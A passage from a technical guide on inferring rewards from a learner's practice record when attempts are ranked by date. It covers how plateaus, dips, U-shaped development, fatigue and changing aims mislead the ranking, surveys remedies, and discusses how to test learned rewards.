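The low error rate limits the damage if the reward learner avoids large weights. Suppose each pair consists of one irregular past-tense form from the early, error-free period and one from the middle period, when 2.5% of forms are wrong. In 97.5% of pairs, both forms are correct, so they provide no evidence about overregularisation. In the other 2.5%, the wrong form is ranked higher because it came later.

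A common precaution is to add a penalty for large weights to the average loss. With a penalty of 0.05w², where w is the weight on an overregularised form, the fitted weight is 0.12, and the model gives "goed" a 53% chance of being preferred to "went". With the 50% error rate of Abe's worst month, the weight would be 1.18 and the chance 76%. Both rewards wrongly favour "goed", but a small advantage from another feature could outweigh the weight of 0.12.

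Without a penalty, the low error rate only makes the weight on "goed" grow more slowly at first. None of these pairs counts against "goed", so its weight grows without limit at either error rate.

The observer's choice of features matters even more. Children start to overregularise at about the time they begin to add -ed reliably to regular verbs, as in "walked". If the observer records only whether a verb ends in -ed, the many correct uses will give that ending a large positive weight. A machine that applied this reward to "go" would always choose "goed", although the child rarely said it. The child's low error rate helps the observer only if the features distinguish "goed" from "walked".

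As with player 3534's failed tactic, a record that continues until the errors stop gives "goed" a negative starting weight only if it contains more correct speech from after the errors than from before them.

### Looking for a U in a record

An overall score is a poor guide to where someone is on a U-shaped curve. Pauls and colleagues cite a study of aiming in which children aged 4.5, 5.5 and 8.5 were equally accurate. They recommend splitting a task into parts and measuring each separately.

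The most useful check is to compare cases where a suspected rule works with cases where it doesn't. Six-year-olds who believe in the centre theory should do well with evenly weighted blocks and badly with the rest. The same check would work for the boat player. Perhaps she used to reach buoys by feel, letting the current carry her, and now points the boat straight at them. If she has become more reliable in still water and less reliable in a current, she is probably applying a rule too widely. If she has got worse in both, tiredness or loss of interest is more likely.

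A learner's explanations can help distinguish early success from late success. Thomas and Johnson describe Karmiloff-Smith's research on how French-speaking children choose words such as "the" and "my". Children began to use the right forms at four or five, later started correcting their own mistakes, and could explain their choices only after that. A learner who succeeds and can explain the exceptions has probably passed the low point, while one who succeeds but can't explain how may not have reached it yet. However, many skilled people can't explain what they do either.

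An observer can't tell from these signs how long the poor period will last. Pauls and colleagues warn that a therapist who expects steady progress might stop an effective treatment because a child gets worse while learning new ways to behave. An observer whose record ends during such a period has the same problem, and analysing that record in more detail won't solve it. Records of other people who have practised the same task for longer can at least show whether learners usually recover, and roughly how long they take.

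## Checking whether the attempts were made under the same conditions

A six-year-old who believes that every block balances at its middle really does balance fewer blocks than before. But a later attempt can also be worse when the learner's skill is the same or better. She may be tired, the task may be harder, or she may be trying to do something else. The PPO agents in Brown and colleagues' test of ranking by date had none of these problems. Dates alone won't show such changes in a person's record, but a few notes about each session often will.

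### Tiredness and cold starts

People slow down quickly when they repeat a movement at full speed. In the experiments in *Human motor fatigability as evoked by repetitive movements*, people tapped a foot, tapped two fingers or moved their eyes from side to side as fast as they could. They slowed by 14% to 22% within 30 seconds, but after a 30-second break they started again at almost their original speed. Someone who assumed that the later parts of each run were better would rank the slowest part highest.

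A tired learner may perform worse and still be learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) describes an experiment on ladder climbing in which one group practised for longer than it rested and another rested for longer than it practised. The first group climbed fewer rungs during training but had caught up by a later test, once the tiredness had gone.

Suppose the boat player makes ten tries on each of two evenings. As she tires, she lets the boat drift for longer: one second on the first try of the evening, two on the second, and so on up to ten. She drifts longer on the later try in all 90 pairs from the same evening. The 100 pairs that span both evenings cancel out, because she drifts longer on the later try in 45, less in 45 and equally long in 10. Overall, she drifts longer on the later try in 135 of 180 untied pairs (75%), so a reward learner would infer that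 she likes to drift. With ten such evenings, the share would fall to 55%, because most pairs would then come from different evenings.

A break removes tiredness but can make the next few tries worse. *The Influence of Movement Initiation Deficits on the Quantification of Retention* describes this short-lived decline, called *warm-up decrement*, as possibly due to the body losing some of its fine adjustment to the task.

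Solum, Lorås and Pedersen (2020), in *A Golden Age for Motor Skill Learning?*, asked 27 people aged about 10, 18 and 40 to throw darts with their left hands, 100 times on each of two days. On average, the 10-year-olds threw worse at the start of the second day and then improved again, while the older groups levelled off for a while. The children still finished 4.77 cm closer to the bull's-eye than they had started. Only nine children took part and their throws varied a lot, so chance may explain part of their temporary decline.

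*The perils of the first try* (Smith, Furley and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In it, 50 non-experts threw darts and swung a pointed hammer at a target. They did each task in 20 rounds of five attempts and stepped away for about 30 seconds between rounds. The table gives the average distance from the target in millimetres.

| Attempt in the round | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
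| Hammering | 14.8 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Darts | 53.9 | 51.9 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 49.7 |

The figures leave out darts that missed the paper. These misses were most common on the first throw, so the real effect in darts is probably larger. Judging by the averages and their spread in hammering, the first blow of a round is better than the last blow of the previous round only about a quarter of the time.

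In a long record, cold starts do less harm than tiredness. One person's 20 rounds give 1,600 pairs that compare the first blow of a round with a blow that wasn't first in its round. The first blow is the later one in 760 pairs and the earlier one in 840, so the errors roughly cancel out. They don't cancel if the record stops just after a break, because the clumsiest attempts then come last, and ranking by date favours whatever the learner did while getting her aim back.

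The start and end times of each session would reveal both problems. Results that get worse towards the end of a session and recover after a break suggest tiredness, while a few poor tries after every break suggest that the learner had not warmed up. The learner's best earlier result probably includes some luck, so it is a poor baseline for judging the effect of a break. In *Aerobic exercise and aerobic fitness level do not modify motor learning*, 38 of 44 people did worse a day later than in their best block of practice, by about 4% on average, but a comparison with a typical block would have shown a smaller drop.

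People may really lose some skill after a very long break. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested this by having people do the task twice in a row. On the second try, they were about as fast as they had been a year earlier, but the quality of their stitching was still lower.

### Drills and mixed practice

A learner's results also depend on the order in which she practises different things. Shea and Morgan (1979), in *Contextual interference effects on the acquisition, retention, and transfer of a motor skill*, taught people three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order as fast as possible. Everyone practised each movement 18 times. One group finished all 18 tries at one movement before starting the next, and the other group mixed the three at random.

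The group that drilled one movement at a time was faster during practice, but the group that mixed the movements was faster overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, point out that after ten days the mixed group was faster whether or not the test mixed the movements, though the gap was much smaller when it didn't.

This is a problem for ranking by date when a learner switches schedules partway through the record. *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021) reports such a switch in two university classes. Both classes did the same homework problems, but one did about three in a row on each topic while the other changed topic with every problem. After four weeks, the classes swapped schedules. Each half of the course ended with a surprise test.

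| | Homework, first half | Test | Homework, second half | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | One topic at a time: 74% | 43% | Mixed: 67% | 47% |
| Class 2 | Mixed: 69% | 54% | One topic at a time: 76% | 27% |

In each half, the class with mixed homework did worse on the homework and better on the test. If an observer ranked Class 1's homework by date, the learned reward would favour jumping between topics and the mistakes that went with it. Ranking Class 2's homework the same way would favour using one technique three times in a row. The observer would infer opposite preferences from two groups of students who presumably all wanted to pass physics.

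The long-term benefit of mixed practice is less certain outside the laboratory. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) combined 54 studies of movement skills. Mixed practice improved results on later tests by 0.92 standard deviations in laboratory studies, but by only 0.23 in sports and other practical settings, where the effect could have been due to chance. Most of the studies were of poor quality. Even so, mixed practice can lower results during training, which is enough to make a ranking by date misleading.

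An ordered list of what the learner practised is enough to show whether the schedule changed. Her opinion of her progress is less useful. In the second half of the physics course, students said they had learned the material well after 48% of the single-topic assignments and 40% of the mixed ones, although they did better on the tests after mixed assignments. Schmidt and Bjork recommend comparing learners on a later test, under equal conditions, once any temporary effects have worn off. If a record includes several such tests, the order of the tests is a better guide to skill than the order of the practice attempts between them.

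### Harder tasks for better learners

People who get good at something often move on to a harder version of it. *The Learning Curve of Endoscopic Lumbar Interbody Fusion* (Ahn, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews five studies of surgeons learning to fuse vertebrae through small incisions. In all five, the surgeons' later operations were shorter, and operating times levelled off after 12 to 29 cases, depending on the study. In one study, patients' outcomes became stable only after 41 cases. Nearly all the operations involved a single level of the spine, so these curves give little evidence of what happens when a surgeon takes on more complicated work.

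Suppose a surgeon does just that after 50 operations. The table gives invented figures for how many operations finished on schedule.

| | First 50 operations | Next 50 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 36 of 40 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Complex cases | 6 of 10 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| All cases | 42 of 50 (84%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The surgeon has improved at both kinds of case, but the overall result is worse because most of the later cases are complex. Ranking by date would reward whatever complex cases have more of, such as bleeding, extra instruments and longer operating times. A machine trained on this reward might choose a difficult operation over an easy one for the same patient. Similarly, if the boat player moves to a harbour with more rocks once she has mastered the first, a reward learner could infer that she likes being near rocks.

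Results can fall much further than this. Samani and Pan's tests used harder problems than the homework, and most of the test problems required students to combine two topics. Classes that had got 67% to 76% of their homework right scored 27% to 54% on the tests. Forgetting probably explains some of that gap, since the students had last seen the topics more than a week before.

The record should include a measure of difficulty for each attempt, such as the level of a game or the type of operation. Someone should rate the difficulty before the attempt, because it is tempting to call a task hard after it has gone badly. The record should also include changes of equipment. In Ahn and colleagues' review, operations averaged 149 minutes with one endoscopic technique and 245 minutes with another, but different surgeons performed them, which may explain some of the difference.

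### When the aim changes

A tennis player who normally avoids her backhand might spend a month of friendly matches hitting as many backhands as she can. She loses more often because, for now, she has stopped trying to win. She isn't tired, her opponents haven't improved, and she isn't exploring, in the sense of testing whether backhands win more points.

Tiredness, practice schedules and difficulty affect how well an attempt serves the learner's aim, but they don't change the aim. There is still one reward to recover, and an observer with good notes can try to allow for the conditions. If the aim changes, there may be no single reward that explains the whole record. The tennis player's later matches are worse if the aim is to win and better if it is to practise backhands, so neither ranking of the matches is right for both aims.

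A reward learner can fit such a record perfectly, with no sign of a problem. Suppose the boat player spends ten tries learning to touch yellow buoys, touching one on the first try, two on the second and so on up to ten. She then ignores the buoys and practises tight turns for ten tries, again going from one to ten. A reward that values a tight turn more than ten yellow buoys can reproduce the date order of all 190 pairs of tries. But she never gave up ten buoys for a turn. She wanted buoys during the first ten tries and turns during the rest, and the learner values turns more only because she practised them second.

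*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) allows the reward to change within a record. Its data come from 244 students who used a computer tutor to learn probability. For ten of the problems, students chose whether to solve the problem alone, work through it with the tutor or look at a worked example. The paper's method, HALIDE, divides each student's record into stretches, groups stretches with similar behaviour and learns a separate policy for each group. It gives more weight to students whose scores rose more between a test before the course and one after it, and doesn't assume that later choices are better.

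Islam and colleagues trained several methods on data from earlier semesters and used them to predict students' choices in a later one. The table compares the accuracy of methods that assume a fixed reward with that of methods that let the reward change.

| Training data | Fixed reward | Changing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Only students with high learning gains | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| All students, equal weights | 70.5% | 69.8% |
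| All students, weighted by learning gain | 69.7% | 77.6% |

Letting the reward change improved predictions in two of the three comparisons. The results varied by seven to nine percentage points between semesters, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. Better predictions also don't prove that the students' aims changed. A student who looks at worked examples early on and solves problems alone later may have wanted to learn probability all along and needed less help as she went. Islam and colleagues inferred the students' aims from their choices and did not ask the students what they were.

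The tennis player might also have a single long-term aim, such as winning a summer tournament, that explains both the matches she tries to win and the ones she uses for practice. But a reward for that aim would have to count how each match affects her future skill. That effect can't be measured directly from her play in one match, so a method that scores each match separately is likely to miss it.

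The most useful record is a note, written before each session, of what the learner is trying to do. An observer who reads "backhands only today" knows not to compare that match with one she was trying to win. Without notes, a sudden change in behaviour that lasts several sessions is a reason to ask her whether her aim changed. If it did, the observer can learn a separate reward for each part of the record, or decide which aim the machine should pursue and use only the attempts she made with that aim.

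## Choosing comparisons and modelling the learner

An observer with notes on the conditions of each attempt can improve a ranking based on date by leaving out unfair comparisons. Other remedies take more work or money. The observer can pay people to judge some of the attempts, rank the attempts by something other than time, or model how the person learns.

### Leaving pairs out

For the surgeon who moved on to complex cases after fifty operations, comparing each of the first fifty operations with each of the next fifty gives 2,500 pairs. Among pairs where only one operation finished on schedule, it was the later one 43% of the time. If the observer compares only cases of the same difficulty, simple or complex, 800 pairs remain and the share rises to 73%. This assumes that the difficulty ratings are correct.

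The observer can also compare only attempts that are far apart in practice. For a player whose skill rises by 0.2σ per attempt, the order-accuracy formula gives these figures for twenty attempts:

| Minimum gap between attempts | Pairs left | Order accuracy | Expected wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all pairs) | 190 | 79% | 39 |
| 5 | 120 | 89% | 13 |
| 10 | 55 | 96% | 2 |
| 15 | 15 | 99% | 0.2 |

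A minimum gap of ten removes about 37 wrong pairs, along with 98 right ones. It also leaves the middle of the record nearly unused, since the tenth and eleventh attempts appear in only one pair each. With a gap of fifteen, the middle ten attempts appear in no pairs.

That can help. In the record of nine attempts where the player touched a red buoy on her bad sixth try, a minimum gap of six leaves six pairs. All six are in the right order, and none includes the sixth try. The reward learner then gives red buoys no weight, so the learned reward would no longer lead a machine to seek them out, but it would not lead a machine to avoid them either.

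Requiring a minimum gap between compared attempts also helps when performance dips briefly. A player who has just taken up a clumsy new method may do worse than in her last few attempts but still better than in her first few, so most of the wrongly ranked pairs are attempts made close together.

Comparing only tries that are far apart doesn't help against a habit that grows with practice, and the learned reward can be bad even when every pair is in the right order. The player described earlier improved for four tries and then spent eight on a plateau, sounding her horn more each time. With a minimum gap of eight, all ten remaining pairs are in the right order, up from 85% of untied pairs, but the later try also has more horn blasts in all ten. A blast starts out with twice the weight of a yellow buoy and still has twice the weight after long training.

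If the record ends inside a long decline, choosing distant pairs lowers order accuracy. When skill falls by 0.2σ per attempt, the table applies in reverse, so order accuracy is 21% over all pairs and 4% with a minimum gap of ten. By requiring that gap, the observer discards the close pairs that were in the right order by luck.

The U-shaped record with levels 8, 5, 3, 6 and 9 shows the same problem. If it stops at the fourth stage, two of the six pairs are in the right order. A minimum gap of two stages leaves three pairs, one of them in the right order, and a minimum gap of three leaves one pair, which is in the wrong order. Requiring a gap helps only when the record includes the fifth stage. A minimum gap of two then raises the share of pairs in the right order from 60% to 67%. The method assumes that performance is better at the end of the record than at the beginning, which the dates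 alone cannot confirm.

### Comparing blocks of attempts

Averaging several attempts reduces luck without throwing any attempts away. If each block contains m attempts with independent luck, and average performance rises by Δ between two blocks, the chance that the later block is better is

Φ(Δ√m / (σ√2))

For the player who gains 0.2σ per attempt, a single attempt beats the one five tries earlier 76% of the time. The average of a block of five attempts beats the average of the previous block 94% of the time. Four such blocks make only six pairs, but about 97% of them should be in the right order. The benefit is smaller if attempts within a block share some of their luck, perhaps because they all come from one evening. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 94% falls to 82%.

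Whole sessions can still make good blocks. The player who let her boat drift longer as each evening went on averaged 5.5 seconds of drifting on both evenings. Comparing the evenings as blocks therefore completely removes the false preference for drifting, provided both sessions are equally long.

Blocks also limit the damage from one bad attempt, though they don't always undo it. If the observer divides the nine attempts with the bad sixth try into three blocks of three, every pair of blocks is in the right order. Red buoys start with a weight of exactly zero. After long training, a red buoy is worth a third of a yellow one, compared with more than five yellow ones when the observer used single attempts. The red buoy's weight still has the wrong sign, because the only red buoy is in the middle block, which training has to rank above the first.

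A method for ranked groups of demonstrators can handle blocks directly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) look for a reward that leaves the widest possible gaps between the scores of neighbouring groups. The reward needn't order the members of a group, and a member can fall on the wrong side of a gap, with a penalty proportional to how far it strays. They applied the method to GPS records from taxi drivers in Hangzhou, whom they ranked by how much of the day they drove without a passenger. This ranking was based on results, and Castro and colleagues say that the method's performance depends directly on the quality of the ranking. An observer who ranks blocks by date can use groups in the same way, but has no similar assurance that the higher-ranked blocks are better.

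Block comparison works best if performance is fairly steady within each block and rises between them. If a block contains both a dip and the leap after it, averaging hides both. Long declines and steadily growing habits remain visible after averaging, and may even become clearer.

### Having people judge a sample

A judge who knows what a good attempt looks like can decide which of two attempts is better when their dates don't show it. Such a judge is hard to find for the harbour game because nobody watching knows the rules. The judge would have to be the player herself or someone else who has played.

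*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* notes that ranking by hand can be tedious and error-prone, and that attempts of similar quality are hard to rank. But if the judge is consistent, a standard sorting method can put twenty attempts in order with at most 69 comparisons, rather than the 190 needed to compare every pair.

For a longer record, the observer could divide the attempts into four blocks. For each of the six combinations of two blocks, a judge who can't see the dates would compare five random pairs of attempts, making 30 judgements in total. If the later attempt wins four or five times, the observer keeps the date order for that combination. If it wins once or never, the observer reverses the order. If it wins two or three times, the observer drops the pairs from that combination.

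Five judgements are enough to detect a large decline but not to settle close cases. If neither block is better, there is still a 19% chance of keeping the order and the same chance of reversing it. More judgements on the doubtful combinations would help.

The observer should correct or drop the date labels, because just adding judgements to them achieves little. Thirty judgements added to 190 date labels make up only 14% of the data. If the date labels consistently favour a bad habit, they will probably outweigh the judgements.

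Brown and colleagues' crowd workers judged games played by machines, and in some games their majority verdicts were often wrong. A judge may also mistake the learner's aim. For example, someone who counts balanced blocks will give a low score to a six-year-old who is testing a theory.

### Replacing the dates

Another option is to ignore the order of the record and create a ranking. This is how D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, works:

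1. Train a machine to imitate the demonstrator.
2. Let it perform the task while replacing some of its actions with random ones. A noise level of 25% means that each action has a 25% chance of being random.
3. Repeat at several noise levels, and rank attempts with less noise above attempts with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX.

For the simulated robots, the experiment generated five attempts at each of 20 noise levels, all from a policy trained to imitate a single demonstration. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188, but −9.5 in Pong, where the best demonstration scored 14. The D-REX results are from the best of three training runs, and every demonstrator was a partly trained software agent.

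The method assumes that the imitation is much better than random play and that noise makes it worse. It doesn't depend on the order of the attempts, so it can suit a plateau on which the player does fairly well. It is a poor choice for a dip. Suppose the observer imitates tries in which the player touched five red buoys on purpose, while random play touches only one. More noise then means fewer red buoys, so the reward learner learns to reward touching them. It would learn to reward keeping to the left bank for the same reason. The observer also needs a simulator or a robot in which to run the noisy imitation, so a set of old videos is not enough.

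#### Estimating how good each phase was

Some methods estimate each demonstrator's ability along with the reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a demonstrator by two quantities. *Accuracy* is how close the reward she acts on is to the true one, and *precision* is how consistently she picks the actions that look best to her. For a single choice, their model is

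P(action a) ∝ exp(βᵢ [r(a) + eᵢ(a)])

Here r is the true reward, eᵢ is demonstrator i's error about it, and βᵢ is her precision. The method fits all three at once.

Each demonstrator in this model has a fixed policy, so the model doesn't describe someone who is learning. An observer could treat each phase of practice as a separate demonstrator, but two problems remain.

The behaviour depends only on the sum of the reward and the error. Suppose the player acts in one phase as though yellow is worth 2 more than red, and in another as though it is worth 1 less. The true difference could be 2, with an error of −3 in the second phase, or −1, with an error of 3 in the first. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other rewards can fit as well as the true one, so the observer needs a reason besides fit to trust one phase over another.

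The method also gives more influence to precise demonstrators when it updates the shared reward. A child who places every block at its middle is consistent, so the method could give more weight to these attempts, made at the low point of a U-shaped development, than to the varied, successful attempts before them. The experiments used both simulated and human-generated demonstrations, but the model treats each demonstrator as fixed.

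#### Setting limits instead of ranks

Kim and colleagues' approach requires less of the observer, who only has to set a limit on how far from optimal each phase could be. They prove that a maximum-entropy method that gives each demonstrator a different precision can, like a ranking, remain wrong by a fixed amount.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated demonstrators crossing a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, of which each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far from optimal the truly best behaviour appeared under the learned reward, with zero meaning optimal. Going from one demonstrator to twenty reduced this error from 0.389 to 0.043. With the maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

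This is promising for someone who masters different parts of a task at different times but is never good at all of them at once, although the demonstrators were simulated. Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer who doesn't know what limits to set could start with generous ones and tighten them gradually while checking the results. An observer who has judged some attempts can add the differences in performance as further constraints.

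### Modelling the demonstrator as a learner

All the remedies so far treat exploration as a source of errors, but with a model of how the player learns, it can become evidence. If she touches a red buoy on her sixth try and never touches one again, the model can attribute the touch to her not knowing what red buoys did and the avoidance to her having found out.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested this idea in simulation. Their observer starts with a list of possible rewards and works through the record once for each of them:

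1. Assume that the learner begins with no knowledge of what each action is worth.
2. Calculate how likely she would be to make the attempt that she actually made.
3. Work out what reward she would have received for it, and update her estimates accordingly.
4. Repeat for the next attempt.

The reward that best predicts the whole record becomes the most probable one. Nothing in this procedure requires later attempts to be better.

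They illustrate the advantage with two buttons that each give an apple or a banana. If each button is equally likely to give either fruit, a person who already knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so her choices are no evidence of her taste. A learner doesn't know this yet. If she gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably prefers apples, and if she switches, she probably prefers bananas.

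A larger test used a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible rewards, so a guess had a 4% chance of being right. A learner could reveal more about the reward than a demonstrator with a fixed policy when their choices were fairly random, but revealed less when their choices were more consistent.

An observer who ignored the learning and assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability of just over 4% after 181 attempts. Getting a detail of the learning model wrong usually did much less harm. Giles and Chan varied λ, which controls how much a learner judges an action by everything that followed it rather than by the next step alone. When the learner's true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as ignoring the learning.

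This is encouraging, but the wrong models were similar to the right one. The learner and observer used the same kind of value estimates, and the observer always knew how random the learner's choices were. Giles and Chan did not test the method on people, and a person who abandons an approach halfway through, or applies a rule too widely for years, may not resemble any of these learners.

A learning model also needs data on how the learner reacts. The first attempt in the apple example provides no such data, because the learner hasn't yet responded to anything. If a record ends with the attempt in which the player touches a red buoy, we can use the model to infer that she may have been exploring, but not what she concluded.

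If a record ends well, a simple compromise is to drop the early attempts and use a standard method on the rest. When Giles and Chan wrongly treated a learner as fixed, the errors were worst in the earliest attempts and shrank as the learner settled down. Dropping the early attempts doesn't help if the later ones belong to a dip in performance.

### What exploration reveals

Researchers have proved more about learning models in *bandit problems*, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* shows how we can estimate how bad an option is from when the learner stops choosing it.

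One of its learners tries every option equally often and drops an option once it is clearly worse. If there are T tries in all and the learner drops an option after trying it n times, the estimated gap between that option and the best one is

gap = 2√(2 ln T / n)

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the boat player will make 1,000 choices between a yellow and a red buoy. If she gives up on red after trying each colour 100 times, the estimated gap between their average payoffs is 0.74. If she gives up after 400 tries of each, the estimate is 0.37. Four times as many tries halves the estimate because a smaller difference takes longer to notice.

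The observer has to know the learner's rule. An observer who doesn't know the rule's exact constants can still work out, for example, that one option is twice as far below the best as another. But under some rules, the observer can learn almost nothing from the choices. For example, a player who decides in advance to experiment for 200 tries and then stick with the better colour will stop experimenting after 200 tries, however large the difference between the colours is. The tests used simulated choices, some based on real data about battery charging, and included no human learners.

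*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) tries to recover what the learner currently believes about the options, which may be wrong. This is a sensible thing to estimate during a dip, since a player who tries a bad tactic may expect it to work. The method uses the probability that the learner chooses each option to infer how much worse she thinks it is than the one she chooses most often.

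The method works only while she is still exploring. Once she picks yellow 99% of the time, very different beliefs about red lead to nearly the same behaviour, so a small error in the measured probability becomes a large error in the inferred belief. Measuring the probabilities also takes many choices made under an unchanged policy, and few people make hundreds of choices without learning from them. In one of their simulations, the learner updated its beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. Even with 500, their formula guarantees the probabilities only to within about nine percentage points, at 95% confidence. Longer batches give more accurate measurements, but the learner then updates less often.

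#### Following beliefs through a real record

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applied a related idea to real decisions. It used US liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020 to estimate how much weight doctors gave to eight features, including the patient's age and whether the blood types matched. One version of the method assumes that the decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The other assumes only that small changes in belief from one decision to the next are more likely than large ones.

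Neither version of the method requires the decision-maker's behaviour to improve over time. To check the method's accuracy, Hüyük and colleagues also simulated decision-makers on real patient data, including one that learned the true reward and then partly forgot it. They call this case particularly challenging because the behaviour doesn't steadily improve. Their comparison methods included T-REX with decisions ranked by date.

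A history of beliefs can help show when someone's priorities changed, but it doesn't identify the best moment. For a child's speech, it might show a growing preference for "goed" followed by a return to "went". An observer whose record stopped at age four would see only the growing preference. The assumption of gradual change also fits poorly when someone switches methods overnight.

*IBCB* (2024) handles decision-makers who update their behaviour in batches. It reduces the problem to a standard type of optimisation and reports tests on synthetic and real-world data.

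### Allowing for a rise and a fall

If performance rises and then falls, an observer could build that shape into the comparisons and let the reward learner estimate the turning point. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested a version of this on 876 corrections from 120 participants, who watched a robot arm move objects and stepped in when they didn't like what it was doing.

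Wang and Fitzgerald compared two assumptions about the moments before a person stepped in: that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse, or that it had improved up to some peak and then got worse. Nobody observed the peak, so the method alternated between estimating its position and fitting the values of the robot's behaviour. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried comparing only neighbouring moments and comparing all pairs. The table shows how well the results identified the person's goal (zero is perfect) and predicted when the person would step in.

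| Assumed shape | Moments compared | Error in the goal | Error in the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | Neighbouring | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Steady fall | All pairs | 0.216 | 1.14 s |
| Rise, then fall | Neighbouring | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Rise, then fall | All pairs | 0.500 | 1.20 s |

The simpler shape did better, and so did comparing neighbouring moments. A more flexible assumption is therefore not necessarily better, even when it sounds more realistic.

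The advantage of neighbouring moments is consistent with the case for comparing distant attempts. Wang and Fitzgerald ordered moments a tenth of a second apart within one robot movement, where there is little luck to average out. When a person makes two successive attempts, luck affects each one separately and can easily hide a small gain in skill.

When a person steps in to correct the robot, the observer also knows that the value is low at that point, because the robot's behaviour had become unacceptable. A record of practice has no such fixed point, so the observer cannot tell a rise and then a fall under one reward from a fall and then a rise under the opposite reward. Before fitting a turning point to such a record, an observer should have someone judge whether the attempts near it were among the best or the worst.

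### Which remedy for which problem

The table assumes that the observer has some idea of what is wrong with the record.

| Remedy | Plateau | Dip | U-shaped development | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only like with like | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Best first step if the notes are good |
| Compare distant attempts | Helps if the record includes earlier progress, but growing habits remain | Helps if the dip is short and still better than the early attempts | Harmful if the record ends in the decline | Can make a lasting change look like progress |
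| Compare blocks | Reduces luck but not habits | Helps if the dip fills only a small part of a block | Doesn't correct the decline | Whole sessions can cancel out tiredness |
| Judge a sample of pairs | Shows whether the order means anything | Shows whether performance fell | Best option if the record can't be extended | Works if the judge knows the conditions and the aim |
| Rank by added noise | Suitable if she plays well | Imitate attempts from outside the dip | Imitate attempts from outside the decline | Imitate attempts made under the same conditions |
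| Estimate expertise or set limits for each phase | Can use the attempts without ordering them | Needs a reason to distrust the dip | A consistent bad phase may get too much weight, or need a generous limit | Treat each set of conditions as a separate phase |
| Model the learner | Little to learn once she stops exploring | Best option if the record shows her reaction | Only if the model allows for long declines | Must include the change in conditions |

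## Testing the learned reward for reversed preferences

Whichever remedy the observer chooses, the learned reward may still have the wrong sign. The usual check is to hold back some of the data and see whether the reward predicts it. If the labels come from dates, passing this check is very weak evidence that the sign is right.

Suppose the player on a plateau sounds her horn more on every try, and the observer holds back the third and sixth of her eight tries and learns a reward from the other six. A reward of one point per horn blast correctly predicts the date order of all 13 pairs that include a held-back try. The true reward, one point per yellow buoy, gets 4 right and 4 wrong, and ties on 5. An observer who chose the more accurate reward would therefore choose the horn reward over the true one.

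Failing the check is more informative than passing it. A failure suggests that the reward learner found nothing that changes steadily with practice, but a reward can pass by tracking either an aim or a habit.

Robotics researchers have the same problem with *value-order correlation*, which measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames in a video. Liang and colleagues included a control that uses only the elapsed time. It got a perfect 1.000, higher than any of the real models. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) notes that the measure can penalise a model for correctly lowering its score after a mistake. It can also be almost unaffected by such drops. The corrected progress labels of Zhao and colleagues decrease in 13.4% of frames but still have a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time.

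### Comparing the reward with a judge

A better test is to have someone who can't see the dates judge which attempt is better in some of the pairs, and to count how often the learned reward ranks them the same way. The observer has to keep these judgements out of the training data, so the test can't include any that were used to correct the labels.

The number of pairs needed depends on how good the reward is. If it agrees with the judge on a share p of pairs, the number that gives an 80% chance of telling p from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

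n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For 60% agreement, this gives 194 pairs. Exact calculations give about 200 pairs for 60%, 50 for 70%, 20 for 80% and 12 for 90%. The same numbers apply to agreement rates equally far below 50%, so a dozen pairs would probably reveal a reward that orders 90% of pairs backwards. A sample that small can't, however, show that a mediocre reward is better than guessing.

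These figures assume that no two pairs share an attempt. A record of twenty attempts has only ten such pairs, and the reward would have to agree with the judge on at least nine of them. A reward that is right 60% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing so. Getting more pairs would require new attempts.

Real reward models can be this weak. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three robot reward models with human judgements of real robot attempts. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing an object, but on only 52–62% for using a tool. Distinguishing 52% agreement from the 50% expected by chance would take nearly 5,000 pairs.

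High overall agreement can also hide a serious fault. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model Robometer scored a success above a failure in 85% of pairs, mainly because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher in only 54% of pairs.

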